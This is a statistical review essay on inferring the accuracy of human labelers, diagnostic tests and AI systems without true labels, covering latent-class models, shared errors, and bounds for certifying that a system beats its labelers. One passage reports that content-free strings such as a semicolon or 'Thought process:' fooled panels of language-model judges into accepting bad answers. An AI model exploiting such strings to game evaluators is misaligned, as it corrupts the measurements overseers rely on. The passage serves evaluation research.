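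These correlations are large enough to make a model falsely appear more accurate than its labeler. Suppose two models and one human labeler are each right on 80% of two-class items. The models' errors have a correlation of 0.39 with each other, and the labeler's errors are independent of theirs. The three-annotator formula estimates accuracy at 89% for each model and 73% for the labeler, a 16-point gap between equally accurate annotators. An evaluator who has only one labeler and adds a second model as the third annotator could easily get a result like this.

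Majority voting doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the vote was wrong even though some model had given the correct answer.

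All of these measurements depend on reference labels, which can also be wrong. If nine judges are right and the reference is wrong, the researchers count nine shared errors. Most of the decidable ImageNet photographs that every classifier in Guo's group failed on had a wrong original label. In the nine-judge study, 51% of the confusions on items that all the judges missed were wrong choices of "contradiction", although only 16.5% of the reference labels were "contradiction". That looks more like a tendency of the models than random labeling mistakes, but the models' threshold for "contradiction" might also differ from people's.

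Kim and colleagues' third dataset has the same problem. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers subtracted a human rating from each model's rating to get its error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these errors was about 0.65. But any mistake in a human rating enters every model's error for that item, so human mistakes alone would make the errors correlate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are subjective.

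For the claim that a system beats its labelers, the most important correlation is between the system's errors and the labelers' errors. None of these studies measures whether a system inherits the mistakes of the people who labeled its training data. The closest evidence is Land's finding that one reward model matched a benchmark's wrong labels about twice as often as its peers did. This shows that a system can absorb label errors, but one example doesn't show how common this is. The rate probably differs between a system trained on the labelers' own work and a general-purpose model that has never seen it.

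### What tests of fit can detect

Adding a fourth annotator leaves six extra frequencies for checking the model. A *goodness-of-fit test* compares the number of items showing each pattern of labels with the number the fitted model predicts. If the differences are larger than chance would produce, at least one of the model's assumptions is false.

In practice these tests often miss the problem. Using simulations based on three real examples, Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016), in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, found that at the sample sizes usual in diagnostic studies, the tests had too little power to detect violations of independence large enough to matter. The standard tests were also unreliable when some patterns of results were rare. A parametric bootstrap, which simulates many datasets from the fitted model and checks how often they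 fit as badly as the real one, worked better in that situation.

A much larger simulation examined whether such tools can at least point to the annotators who share errors. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated four tests. Only tests 1 and 2 shared errors, and only among people with the disease. Theie study varied sample size, prevalence, test accuracy and the strength of the dependence across 504 settings. For each setting, it generated 1,000 datasets and fitted the ordinary model, which assumes independence.

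The residual correlation plot, a common tool, shows how far the observed correlation between each pair of tests is from the one the model predicts. It flagged tests 3 and 4, which were independent, in 65% of datasets, and flagged the pair that shared errors in 12%. Chi-squared tests on each pair also flagged the independent pair more often (50% of datasets) than the pair that shared errors (10%).

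In one of the settings, all four tests have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and half of the people have the disease. Independent tests would agree on 82% of people, but shared errors raise the agreement between tests 1 and 2 to 87%. The model accounts for this by overestimating the accuracy of those two tests and adjusting its other estimates to compensate. It then predicts 86% agreement for tests 1 and 2, close to the real figure, but only 79% for tests 3 and 4, which actually agree on 82%. The misfit therefore appears between tests 3 and 4, which don't share errors. If tests 1 and 2 were a system and the labeler whose mistakes it had learned, someone reading the plot would suspect the other labelers instead.

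Across all settings, the model overestimated the sensitivity of tests 1 and 2 by a median of about 9 percentage points, and by about 40 points or more in the worst 2.5% of cases. Its 95% credible intervals, which should contain the true value about 95% of the time, contained these sensitivities only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 people, that share fell to about 5%, because more data narrows the intervals without moving them toward the true values.

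Detecting misfit was easier than identifying the pair. The residual correlations showed some misfit in 74% of datasets, and the overall chi-squared test in 68%. With 500 people, the figures were 59% and 51%. A satisfactory fit with a few hundred items is therefore weak evidence that errors are independent.

The tools worked in a few settings. When tests 3 and 4 had 90% sensitivity and specificity and tests 1 and 2 had only 60%, the estimates were unbiased on average and the plot always identified the right pair. The two accurate tests agreed so often that the model's estimates followed them rather than tests 1 and 2. But evaluators can't tell whether they are in this situation unless they already know which annotators are accurate.

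### Models that allow for shared errors

If independence is doubtful, the obvious remedy is to add shared errors to the model. One kind of model adds a covariance for a pair of annotators. The probability that both correctly label a positive item is then the product of their sensitivities plus an extra term. Another kind gives each item a hidden number, s, which affects several annotators at once. Annotator j's sensitivity on that item becomes

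σ(αⱼ + βⱼs),

where s comes from a standard normal distribution and βⱼ measures how strongly it affects the annotator. In medicine s might represent the severity of a disease, and in an image dataset it might represent how blurred a picture is.

The data can't support estimates of every possible covariance between annotators' errors. Four annotators form six pairs, and each pair can share errors on positive items, negative items or both, which makes 12 covariances. Only six frequencies are available to estimate them, so the analyst has to decide in advance which annotators might share errors.

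Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that choosing the wrong form of dependence can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. They also showed that with few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which form is right. According to a research summary from the NIH, the US medical research agency, distinguishing the competing models is "generally nearly impossible". Pepe and Janes note that when Albert and Dodd fitted different dependence models to the same data, the estimates of test performance varied widely. The two-verdict example is an extreme case, in which the accounts fit equally well but lead to different conclusions about who is better.

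### What the right dependence model gains

When the analyst does know which annotators share errors, the improvement can be large. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five tests on 500 people, half of them infected. Four were antibody tests, with a typical sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 90%. The fifth represented a laboratory culture, which tests for the bacteria directly. It had the same sensitivity but a specificity of 99%, and its errors were independent of the other tests' errors. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of four arrangements: no shared errors among the antibody tests, shared errors in infected people, shared errors in uninfected people, and shared errors in both groups.

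When the antibody tests shared errors in infected people, the model that assumed independence underestimated the culture test's specificity. Its 95% credible interval contained the true value in only 8% of datasets, compared with 97% for a model with the right dependence. This is probably because, when all four antibody tests miss an infected person and the culture is positive, the independence model classifies the person as healthy and counts the culture's correct result as a false positive. The same would happen to an AI system that correctly finds cases all its labelers miss.

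When the tests shared no errors in infected people, allowing for such errors reduced precision by at most 2%. Keddie and colleagues therefore recommend allowing for them even when they seem unlikely. The most general model, which allowed for shared errors in both infected and uninfected people, failed the checks on the fitting algorithm in 3% to 13% of datasets, depending on the arrangement. It also gave much less precise estimates for the culture test.

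Keddie and colleagues also tested the older practice of treating the culture as perfect, and the resulting intervals never contained the true specificity of the antibody tests. They consider wrongly assuming independence still much better than treating an imperfect test as a gold standard. This comparison is relevant to AI evaluation, where the usual alternative to a latent-truth model is to treat the labelers' majority vote as the truth.

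They then reanalyzed results from 320 patients in Thailand with suspected melioidosis, a bacterial infection. All five tests were positive for 69 patients, but the independence model predicted only 49 such patients. The model with shared errors in both infected and uninfected patients predicted 65 and had the best predictive performance. The accuracy estimates varied considerably between models. Culture's estimated sensitivity was 61% under independence, 74% with shared errors only in uninfected patients, and 67% with shared errors in both groups. For one of the antibody tests, estimated specificity under the same three models was 76%, 62% and 65%. The best fit is a reason to prefer the last set of estimates, but it does not prove them right, because nobody knows the true values for these patients.

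### Letting the model find the shared errors

Analysts often don't know which annotators share errors. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) tried to infer this from the data. They included a term for every pair of tests and gave each one a *shrinkage prior*, which pulls the term toward zero unless the data strongly favor another value.

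The simulation covered four situations. Three came from real studies of tests for HIV, visceral leishmaniasis (a parasitic disease) and childhood tuberculosis, and the fourth was an artificial case in which the tests shared errors on both diseased and healthy people. Combining these with three ways of generating data and three sample sizes gave 36 scenarios of 1,250 datasets each. The researchers tried the shrinkage priors on a subset of these.

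The priors worked reasonably well when errors were shared only among diseased people and the researchers built this restriction into the model. The bias was then about as small as when the researchers specified the right pairs themselves. The model was less good at identifying the pairs, and with 2,000 people it found about half of the real dependencies in the leishmaniasis and tuberculosis scenarios.

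In the artificial case, the researchers allowed for shared errors in both groups, and the model found only 13% to 15% of them. The fitting algorithm reached a stable answer for only 78% of datasets, and for 43% to 59% with 5,000 people. These problems arose partly because the model had 31 unknowns, exactly as many as the independent frequencies that five tests supply. Five tests form ten pairs, so allowing for shared errors in both groups adds 20 terms to the 11 ordinary unknowns.

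Even a model of the same form as the one that generated the data needed a large sample. In the tuberculosis scenario, it overestimated the sensitivity of two tests by about 7 points on average with 2,000 people, and the bias was substantially smaller with 5,000. Many evaluations of AI systems have labels from several people on far fewer items.

In the HIV scenario, the independence model fitted the data badly but still gave unbiased estimates. Only two of the four tests shared errors, and the other two each detected more than 99% of infections, so the model could probably identify the infected people from those two. A bad fit is therefore a reason to doubt the estimated accuracies, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. With three annotators, the model always fits perfectly, so checking the fit can't give a reason to doubt them.

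### Shared biases among language-model judges

Panels of language models usually have more members than panels of medical tests, which gives a statistical model more data. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses this to separate the quality of an answer from biases that affect many judges, such as a preference for long answers. The method, which Ahn included in the comparison described earlier, first looks for direct links between particular judges. It then attributes the remaining correlation to a few hidden factors. One of these is supposed to be quality, and the others are *confounders*, which are influences on the scores unrelated to quality.

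The researchers tested two versions on 12 datasets, with panels of 11 to 20 small models. On the six datasets with numerical scores, the version for continuous data always had the lowest error. It cut error by up to 26.8% compared with majority vote, but on the dataset with that largest cut, it improved on a plain average by only about 9%. The other six datasets had yes-or-no labels or preferences between two answers. The version for discrete data beat every older method on five of these, while the continuous version did so on only two.

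Dawid–Skene's labels were right about 55% of the time on two of those six datasets, compared with 70% for majority vote. Shared biases are a plausible cause, but they can't be the whole explanation, because MACE also assumes conditional independence and scored about 73% on both.

A test with deliberately bad answers gives stronger evidence that the judges share weaknesses. The answers used strings with no meaningful content, such as a semicolon or the words "Thought process:", to fool the judges. Majority vote accepted between 44% and 67% of them, depending on the string. The discrete version of CARE accepted none for two of the six strings, but between 37% and 50% for the other four. Modeling a shared weakness can evidently reduce its effect without eliminating it.

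CARE also has to identify which hidden factor is quality, which the judges' scores don't determine. By default it chooses the factor that accounts for the most shared variation, assuming that quality influences all judges while biases are weaker or affect only some of them. If nearly every judge strongly preferred long answers, the method could choose length instead of quality. When this seems possible, Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice against a small set of human ratings. That is sensible if the aim is to match human judgment, but if the question is whether a system is more accurate than the people who supplied those ratings, the check can build their shared mistakes into the definition of quality.

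## Is the class that the model infers the truth?

A latent-truth model divides the items into the classes that best explain the labels, and users treat those classes as the truth. The inferred classes can differ from the true ones even when the model fits the labels perfectly. If several radiologists call a scan positive whenever they notice a dense shadow, the class that best explains their labels is "scans with a dense shadow". That class includes scans of some healthy patients and leaves out scans of some patients who have cancer.

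### Why the estimated error rates tend to be too low

Uebersax worked out one consequence in 1988, and Spencer later extended the result. For a two-class task, let α and β be an annotator's false-positive rate and miss rate measured against the latent class. The result needs two conditions:

1. α + β ≤ 1, which means that the annotator tracks the latent class at least as well as chance.
2. Among items in the same latent class, the annotator is equally likely to answer "positive" whether the item is truly positive or truly negative.

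If both hold, the annotator's real error rates are at least as high as the model's. To see why, suppose that a share a of the truly negative items ends up in the positive latent class. By condition 2, the annotator treats these items like any others in that class and labels them positive at the rate 1 − β. The annotator labels the remaining true negatives positive at the rate α. The real false-positive rate is the average of the two:

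(1 − a)α + a(1 − β) = α + ad, where d = 1 − α − β.

If a share b of the truly positive items ends up in the negative latent class, the same argument gives a real miss rate of β + bd. Neither correction can lower an error rate, because a and b are shares and Condition 1 ensures that d is not negative. This applies to every annotator at once, because fitting the model in effect selects the classes that make all the annotators look as consistent as possible.

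A survey of 954 University of Maryland graduates shows how large the effect can be. Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau (2008), whose figures Spencer reports, asked each graduate about bad grades in three ways and fitted a latent-class model to the answers. They then checked university records to see who had received a D or an F.

| Question | Missed bad grades: model | Missed bad grades: records | False reports: model | False reports: records |
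|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ever received a D or F? | 2.1% | 26.2% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| 2. Ever received an unsatisfactory or failing grade? | 45.1% | 59.0% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 3. What was your worst grade? | 1.2% | 25.0% | 3.2% | 2.9% |

For question 1, the model estimated a miss rate less than a tenth of the real one. Only the false reports for question 3 contradict the theorem, and Spencer notes that such a small difference could be due to chance.

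Dividing the increase in each miss rate by d gives estimates of b of 25%, 26% and 25% for the three questions. This suggests that the model put about a quarter of the graduates with a bad grade in the latent class for people without one, probably because they would not admit to the grade or did not remember it, however the question was worded. The model's "bad grade" class was roughly the people who report a bad grade. Measured against that class, question 1 is right for about 98% of graduates, but the records imply about 83%.

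### What happens to the gap between two annotators

The correction is proportional to d, so the model overstates an annotator's accuracy more when it rates that annotator higher. In the survey, the model overstated the gap between the miss rates of questions 1 and 2, giving 43.0 points compared with 32.8 in the records. It understated the gap between questions 1 and 3, giving 0.9 points compared with 1.2 in the records.

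A ranking by balanced accuracy is safer. Subtracting both corrected error rates from 1 gives d(1 − a − b), so every annotator's d is multiplied by the same factor. As long as a + b is below 1, the order stays the same and the gaps get smaller. A ranking by ordinary accuracy can change, because the prevalence changes too. Suppose the positive and negative latent classes each contain half of the items. Every item in the positive class is truly positive, but so are half of those in the negative class. A liberal annotator labels every item in the positive class positive, along with 60% of those in the negative class. A cautious annotator labels half of the positive class positive and nothing else. The model estimates the liberal annotator's accuracy at 70% and the cautious one's at 75%, but their true accuracies are 75% and 50%.

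Both conditions hold in that example, but condition 2 would fail for a system that can detect what its labelers miss. If the labelers share a misconception, the system's correct answers depend on the truth in a way that the latent class doesn't capture. The model can then overstate the system's error rate, as in the earlier example of labelers who shared half of their mistakes. The Dawid–Skene model assumes condition 2, but real items may not satisfy it.

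Spencer divides the total error in an estimated error rate into three parts. The first, sampling error, shrinks as the dataset grows. The second comes from faults in the model or in how researchers selected the cases, and better methods can reduce it. The third, which Spencer calls invalidity, is the difference between the error rate measured against the latent class and the error rate measured against the true class. It depends on what the user means by "true".

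### Guilt in fact and guilt as proved

The "true" verdict in a criminal trial can depend on what the defendant did or on whether the prosecution met the legal standard of proof. Suppose a defendant committed the crime but the evidence is too weak to prove it. If the jury acquits and the judge would have convicted, the judge is right under the first meaning and the jury is right under the second. With enough trials like this, the same verdicts could make judges more accurate than juries under the first meaning and less accurate under the second.

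Spencer applied a latent-class model to 271 trials held in 2000–01 in Los Angeles, Washington, the Bronx and Maricopa County, Arizona. The data for each trial included the jury's verdict, the verdict the judge would have given, and ratings by both the jury and the judge of how strong the evidence was. The model estimated that juries convicted 25% of the defendants who should have gone free and judges would have convicted 37%. It also estimated that juries acquitted 14% of the defendants who should have been convicted and judges would have acquitted 2%.

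These figures don't specify which meaning of "should" applies. The latent class is closer to guilt as proved, because the verdicts and ratings are all reactions to the evidence in court and can't separate a guilty defendant from an innocent one when the evidence against both looks the same. Spencer extended the theorem to models that include features of each case, such as the strength of evidence, and used it to calculate how far the estimates could be from the truth under either meaning. By that calculation, the jury's 25% is practically a minimum, and the judge's 37% could be up to 18 points too high. These bounds need further assumptions that Spencer considers plausible but can't test. The trials were also a convenience sample, so the rates may not apply to other courts.

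### A dispute about leptospirosis

Medical researchers have used a latent-class model to argue that the accepted standard for diagnosing leptospirosis was worse than the tests it was used to evaluate. Leptospirosis is a bacterial infection that is easily confused with dengue or malaria. Under the standard, a patient counts as infected if the bacteria grow in a blood culture or a microscopic agglutination test (MAT) finds enough antibodies. Doctors in Thailand noticed that some patients who were negative by this standard kept testing positive on newer tests. *Fool's Gold* (Limmathurotsakul, Turner and colleagues, 2012) reanalyzed data from 1,652 patients in four studies with a model that did not assume the standard was perfect.

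The newer tests included a lateral flow test, which is a rapid strip test for antibodies, and PCR, which detects the bacteria's genetic material. The table compares the two analyses. The prevalence is for the 371 patients who had both the lateral flow test and PCR.

| | Reference treated as perfect | Latent-class model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the reference | 100% | 55.5% |
| Sensitivity of lateral flow | 87.6% | 85.6% |
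| Specificity of lateral flow | 70.5% | 96.2% |
| Sensitivity of PCR | 55.5% | 52.7% |
| Specificity of PCR | 82.5% | 97.2% |
| Prevalence | 36.9% | 57.4% |

According to the model, most of the lateral flow test's apparent false positives were real infections that the reference had missed. Limmathurotsakul and colleagues gave biological reasons to believe this. The bacteria are in the blood only during the first week of an untreated infection, and antibodies can take several weeks to reach a level that MAT can detect. A third of the patients never gave the second blood sample that MAT needs to detect a rise in antibodies. Excluding those patients raised MAT's estimated sensitivity from 49.8% to 70.3%.

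The model allowed for shared errors between culture and PCR and between MAT and each of the other antibody tests. But it still assumed that every patient was in one of two states, infected or not. Schofield, Maze and colleagues (2021) questioned this kind of assumption in *On the robustness of latent class models for diagnostic testing*, using an evaluation of rapid leptospirosis tests in Tanzania as their example. They found that when a two-state model is fitted to patients who are really in three or more states, the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence can be badly biased, and the usual tests of fit cannot routinely detect the problem.

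An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 20% of patients have leptospirosis now, another 20% had it in the past and still have antibodies, and 60% have never had it. The reference standard is positive for 95% of current infections and 2% of everyone else. Two rapid antibody tests are positive for 90% of patients with a current or past infection and 5% of the rest. Since the rapid tests can't distinguish current from past infection, a two-state model fits these data exactly, with "has antibodies" as its positive class. It estimates the reference's sensitivity at 48.5% and the rapid tests' specificity at 95%, but the real figures for current infection are 95% and 74%. Because the model already fits exactly, more data would not reveal the mistake.

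Extra states occur in practice. *Using a Nonparametric Multilevel Latent Markov Model to Evaluate Diagnostics for Trachoma* applied models with two, three and four states to repeated tests for trachoma, an infectious eye disease. The three-state model best described the patients in Tanzania, and the four-state model best described those in The Gambia. The states appear to correspond to different stages of infection and disease.

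Past infection probably doesn't explain the Thai results, even though the invented figures look much like them. Limmathurotsakul and colleagues' published percentages imply that 234 of the 371 patients were negative by the reference standard. Of these, 69 were positive on lateral flow, and PCR found bacterial material in 31 of them (45%). PCR was positive for 6% of the patients who were negative on both the reference standard and lateral flow, and for 55.5% of those who were positive by the reference standard. The disputed patients' PCR results, which don't depend on antibodies, were therefore much closer to those of infected patients than uninfected ones. This comparison doesn't rely on the latent-class model, and it makes credible the main conclusion that the reference standard misses many infections.

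The exact figure of 55.5% is less certain, because nearly half of the 1,652 patients had only culture and MAT results. As with any two annotators, two tests alone were not enough, so the analysis also assumed that culture is never falsely positive and that each test is equally accurate at every hospital.

*Statistics in Medicine* published two commentaries on Schofield and colleagues' paper. Albert (2021) wrote one, titled *Continued controversy in using latent class models for estimating diagnostic accuracy*. Albert had been warning about these models since the 2004 paper with Dodd, and the two had later proposed using a gold-standard test on a fraction of the patients, as NIH describes. Dendukuri, who had helped to develop models for correlated tests that the Thai researchers cited, wrote the other. Schofield and colleagues replied to both in a rejoinder and called the commentaries "insightful".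 Researchers kept using these models after the exchange, and the simulations by Keddie and colleagues appeared two years later.

### Items with no single right answer

Whether a patient has leptospirosis has a single right answer even if nobody knows it, but whether a joke is offensive may not. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), which studies the detection of sexism in Arabic, summarizes research that treats some disagreement as information about the items or the annotators. In one of its examples, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. They found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings and that noise alone could not explain it.

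HateXplain, a dataset of posts labeled for hate speech, provides more direct evidence. Its annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts that annotators disagreed about calling hateful or merely offensive, and measured how much two annotators' highlights overlapped, from 0 for no words in common to 1 for identical selections. The average was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed. Careless reading is therefore an unlikely explanation for the disagreement, although an annotator could read carefully and still misunderstand the definition of hate speech.

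The Dawid–Skene model can't represent two legitimate readings of an item, so it treats one of them as error. Suppose ten annotators judge whether posts are offensive, and 40% of the posts are clearly harmless, 30% are clearly offensive and 30% are crude jokes. Seven strict annotators call every joke offensive, three lenient ones call every joke harmless, and all ten label the other posts correctly. The model fits best when it puts the jokes in the offensive class. It then rates the strict annotators as perfect and the lenient ones as 70% accurate, with a sensitivity of only 50%. With three strict annotators and seven lenient ones, the jokes move to the harmless class and the strict annotators are rated 70% accurate. An AI system that followed the strict standard would give the same answers in both cases, but it would score 100% with the first group and 70% with the second.

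Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, found a similar pattern in DICES, two datasets in which many people judged whether conversations were safe or unsafe. Kohli ran Dawid–Skene on samples of 3 to 20 annotators per conversation. The model gave one answer a probability above 99% for 92% of the conversations in one dataset and 98% in the other. By its estimates, annotators recognized 78% to 83% of unsafe conversations but only 50% to 61% of safe ones. Kohli's explanation is that the model treats legitimate minority "safe" votes as a sign of incompetence.

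Kohli also measured how far the model's probabilities were from the full distribution of votes, using a distance on which 0 means identical. With ten annotators per conversation in the more complete dataset, the distance was 0.107 for Dawid–Skene and 0.014 for the plain vote shares. The comparison favors the vote shares because the standard is also a set of vote shares. As Kohli acknowledges, the result shows that the model's answers differ from the votes, but it doesn't show that the votes are right. A person who votes "safe" after missing dangerous advice has made a mistake, and the model should discount that vote.

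### Testing for a shared truth

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a way to find out which kind of disagreement a task produces. They distinguish a shared truth, which is the same for everybody, from individual truths, where each annotator has a stable reading of their own. Their test requires annotators to judge one another's labels. The log odds that annotator k accepts the label annotator i gave to item j are

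c + (effect of i) + (effect of k) + (effect of j) + (effect of the pair i, k),

where c is a constant. The test compares how much each effect varies. If there is a shared truth, the items should account for most of the variation, because some are hard for everyone and the annotators otherwise behave alike. If truths are individual, more of it should come from the annotators and from particular pairs, since people with similar readings will keep accepting each other's labels.

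Chew and colleagues tried the test on VariErr, a dataset of 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Two months later, the same four people judged all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. The variance was 1.16 for the person judging, 0.94 for the item, 0.23 for the pair and 0.02 for the person who wrote the label.

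The paper concludes that individual truths describe this task better, but the result looks more mixed. Items varied about four times as much as pairs did, and the largest component of the variation may only reflect that some people are stricter judges than others. The pairs also include each annotator judging their own labels, so part of the pair effect could come from people agreeing with themselves.

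Another of their results is better evidence for individual readings. The odds that a label differed from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items. Yet the odds that annotators later rejected their own labels were about a third lower on the ambiguous items. Annotators who disagreed with the consensus on those items mostly stood by their answers.

Even a clear result would not prove that several answers were right. Chew and colleagues point out that two annotators may agree because they use the same faulty shortcut or had the same training, and that specialists may form one group and novices another. In the last case, the specialists may be right. The test would give much the same result if an AI system and one expert agreed because they were right and everyone else was wrong.

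### The latent class as a consensus

Supporters of latent-class models can accept much of this criticism and still find the latent class useful as a consensus. Unlike a majority vote, it gives less weight to people who guess. It also provides one consistent standard for comparing annotators. Chew and colleagues consider a single consensus label appropriate for tasks where the items account for most of the disagreement. Otherwise, they recommend measuring how well a system predicts the range of answers or the answers of particular groups.

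Some researchers also prefer the latent class to the alternatives. One alternative common in medicine is a composite reference standard, a fixed rule such as counting a patient as infected if any of several tests is positive. The Pai TB Group, which studies tuberculosis, reports that MacLean and colleagues found latent-class estimates easier to interpret than composite standards for tests of tuberculosis outside the lungs. This is a reason to use the latent class, but it doesn't show that the class is the truth. Bertrand and colleagues made a similar distinction in a 2005 paper that Spencer cites, suggesting that Hui and Walter's method "may be more useful in assessing agreement than diagnostic performance".

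On this reading, a model that estimates accuracy at 95% for a system and 80% for its labelers supports only the claim that the system matches the consensus class more reliably than the labelers do. That could be a good reason to use the system to apply an agreed standard consistently. But in the crude jokes example, a strict system would get the same kind of lead over the three lenient annotators just by sharing the majority's taste.

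## Can a system be certified as better than its labelers without any true labels?

Evaluators who have only human labels can try two ways of showing that a system is more accurate than its labelers. They can enter the system as one more annotator in a latent-class model and compare the estimated accuracies. Or they can skip those estimates and calculate an upper bound on the labelers' average accuracy and a lower bound on the system's accuracy. If the system's lower bound is above the labelers' upper bound, the system is more accurate than the labelers are on average.

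Both approaches rely on agreement rates, so both need an assumption about how the system's mistakes relate to the labelers'. Every method needs such an assumption, because the same labels can come from a system that is better than its labelers or from one that is worse, as in the earlier example with two verdicts.

### Entering the system as an annotator

Lehner (2015), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings*, worked out a simple relative of the latent-class approach for systems that may be much more accurate than the experts who check them. The method assumes that all labelers have the same accuracy p on every item and spread their errors evenly over the wrong labels. With K classes, two labelers then agree at the rate

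a = p² + (1 − p)²/(K − 1).

If labelers agree a third of the time on a task with four classes, for example, each is right on 50% of items. The method then calculates the probability of each class for every item from the labelers' answers, much as the E-step does. Finally, it compares the system's answers with the most probable labels. If those labels have probability q of being right and the system matches them at the rate m, its accuracy is

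θ = ((K − 1)m − (1 − q))/(Kq − 1).

With two classes, this is the earlier correction for imperfect reference labels, (r − α)/(s − α), where r = m, s = q and α = 1 − q. Unlike in the Dawid–Skene model, the system's answers don't affect the inferred labels. The formula still assumes that the system's mistakes are independent of the labelers'.

Lehner tested the method on simulated data with five classes and three labelers who were each right on 60% of items. With 5,000 items, the estimates for a system with 90% accuracy were close to 90%, although kappa between the labelers was only about 0.25. With 200 items, the estimates were consistently within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy.

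Lehner then let the labelers differ in accuracy, made some items harder for everyone and made some wrong answers more tempting than others. Together these changes raised the agreement between labelers, so the method overestimated their accuracy and underestimated the accuracy of a strong system. When the labelers were right about 40% of the time, the method estimated the accuracy of a 90% accurate system at around 60%. An evaluator who mainly wants to avoid false claims of superiority might accept errors in that direction. But none of the simulated systems had learned from the labelers, and systems that have are the most likely to produce errors in the other direction.

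Lehner also warns against using the method on forecasts. A doctor's diagnosis is a response to a disease the patient already has. The outcome that a prognosis predicts hasn't happened yet, so doctors can respond only to present evidence about it. Several doctors may make the same forecast because they interpret that evidence the same way, and their agreement is then weak evidence of the outcome.

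### A system trained on its labelers' answers

Many systems that evaluators want to compare with people learned the task from human labels, and they can still be better than their labelers. Xu, Walder and Xu, in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, cite a 1970 paper by Goldberg, which found that a model trained to imitate experts' judgments could be more accurate than the experts. But such a model also tends to learn the mistakes its labelers share, so conditional independence is hard to defend.

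Suppose a task has two equally common classes, and the labelers' shared understanding gives the wrong answer for 10% of the items in each class. Each labeler also departs from that understanding on a random 15% of items. A system trained on their labels departs from it on 3%. Another system, developed without human labels, is right on 90% of items, and its errors are independent of the shared understanding's errors. The table shows what a latent-class model would estimate with two such labelers and both systems as annotators.

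| Annotator | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each labeler | 85% | 78% |
| System trained on human labels | 97% | 87.6% |
| System developed without them | 82% | 90% |

The model fits these data perfectly, because the latent class is the labelers' shared understanding and all departures from it are independent. It correctly ranks the trained system above the labelers, but it overstates the gap and ranks the most accurate annotator last.

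Evaluators can reduce the problem by taking the test labels from people who did not label the training data, since the system can't have learned those people's personal habits. This doesn't help when both groups share a misunderstanding.

### A ceiling on the labelers' average accuracy

Xu and colleagues released their paper in 2021 and published a revised version at ICLR in 2023. They bound accuracy instead of estimating it, so they don't need to assume that the labelers' errors are independent.

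Suppose J labelers have accuracies p₁, …, p_J, with average p̄, and labelers i and j agree on a share aᵢⱼ of items. Each labeler always agrees with themselves, so aᵢᵢ = 1. The ceiling is the square root of the average agreement over all pairs, including these self-pairs:

U = √((1/J²) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ).

The proof takes three steps:

1. Two labelers who are both right give the same label, so aᵢⱼ is at least the probability that both are right.
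2. The paper assumes that labelers' successes are positively correlated, meaning that a labeler is at least as likely to be right on an item that another labeler got right as on items in general. The probability that both are right is then at least pᵢpⱼ.
3. Adding up over all J² pairs gives Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ≥ (Σᵢ pᵢ)² = J²p̄². Dividing by J² and taking the square root gives U ≥ p̄.

The ceiling holds even without the assumption in step 2. If a share w of the labelers is right on an item, both labelers are right in a share w² of the pairs, counting self-pairs. The average of w² over all items is at least the square of the average of w, which is p̄². So U is at least p̄ however the labelers' mistakes are related. Shared errors can only raise the ceiling and make the test harder for the system to pass, whereas in a latent-class model they can push the estimates in either direction.

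Self-pairs make the ceiling higher than it needs to be when there are few labelers. Xu and colleagues therefore also use a tighter ceiling, Uₑ, which leaves them out:

Uₑ = √(average of aᵢⱼ over pairs of different labelers).

If five labelers each label 80% of two-class items correctly and their errors are independent, every pair agrees on 68% of the items. This gives U = 86.3% and Uₑ = 82.5%. The two ceilings converge as the number of labelers grows.

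The tighter ceiling, Uₑ, does need positive correlation, and it is guaranteed only if the labelers are also equally accurate. Suppose two of three labelers are always right and the third guesses between two classes. Their average accuracy is 83.3%, but Uₑ is only 81.6%. The shortfall is usually small. If three labelers' accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, correcting for that spread would raise a ceiling of 93.9% by less than 0.1 points.

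The tighter ceiling also holds if each item's labelers are drawn at random from a large pool of people. The probability that two of them are both right on an item is then w², so the argument above applies.

### A floor under the system's accuracy

The floor is simply the system's score against the reference label, which in this method combines the labels of all the labelers, for example by majority vote. Let r be that score and θ the system's true accuracy. When the reference is right, matching it and being right are the same thing. The two quantities can differ only on items where the reference is wrong:

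θ − r = P(reference wrong, system right) − P(reference wrong, system gives the same wrong label).

The score is therefore a lower bound on the system's accuracy exactly when the system corrects at least as many of the reference's mistakes as it repeats. Xu and colleagues ensure this by assuming that, when the reference is wrong, the system is at least as likely to give the true label as any particular wrong one.

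The 2023 version illustrates this with two annotators. The first is right on 70% of items. The second is right on 80% of the items that the first gets right and 60% of the rest, so its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 74%. The two agree on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 68% of items, which is a valid lower bound on the second annotator's accuracy.

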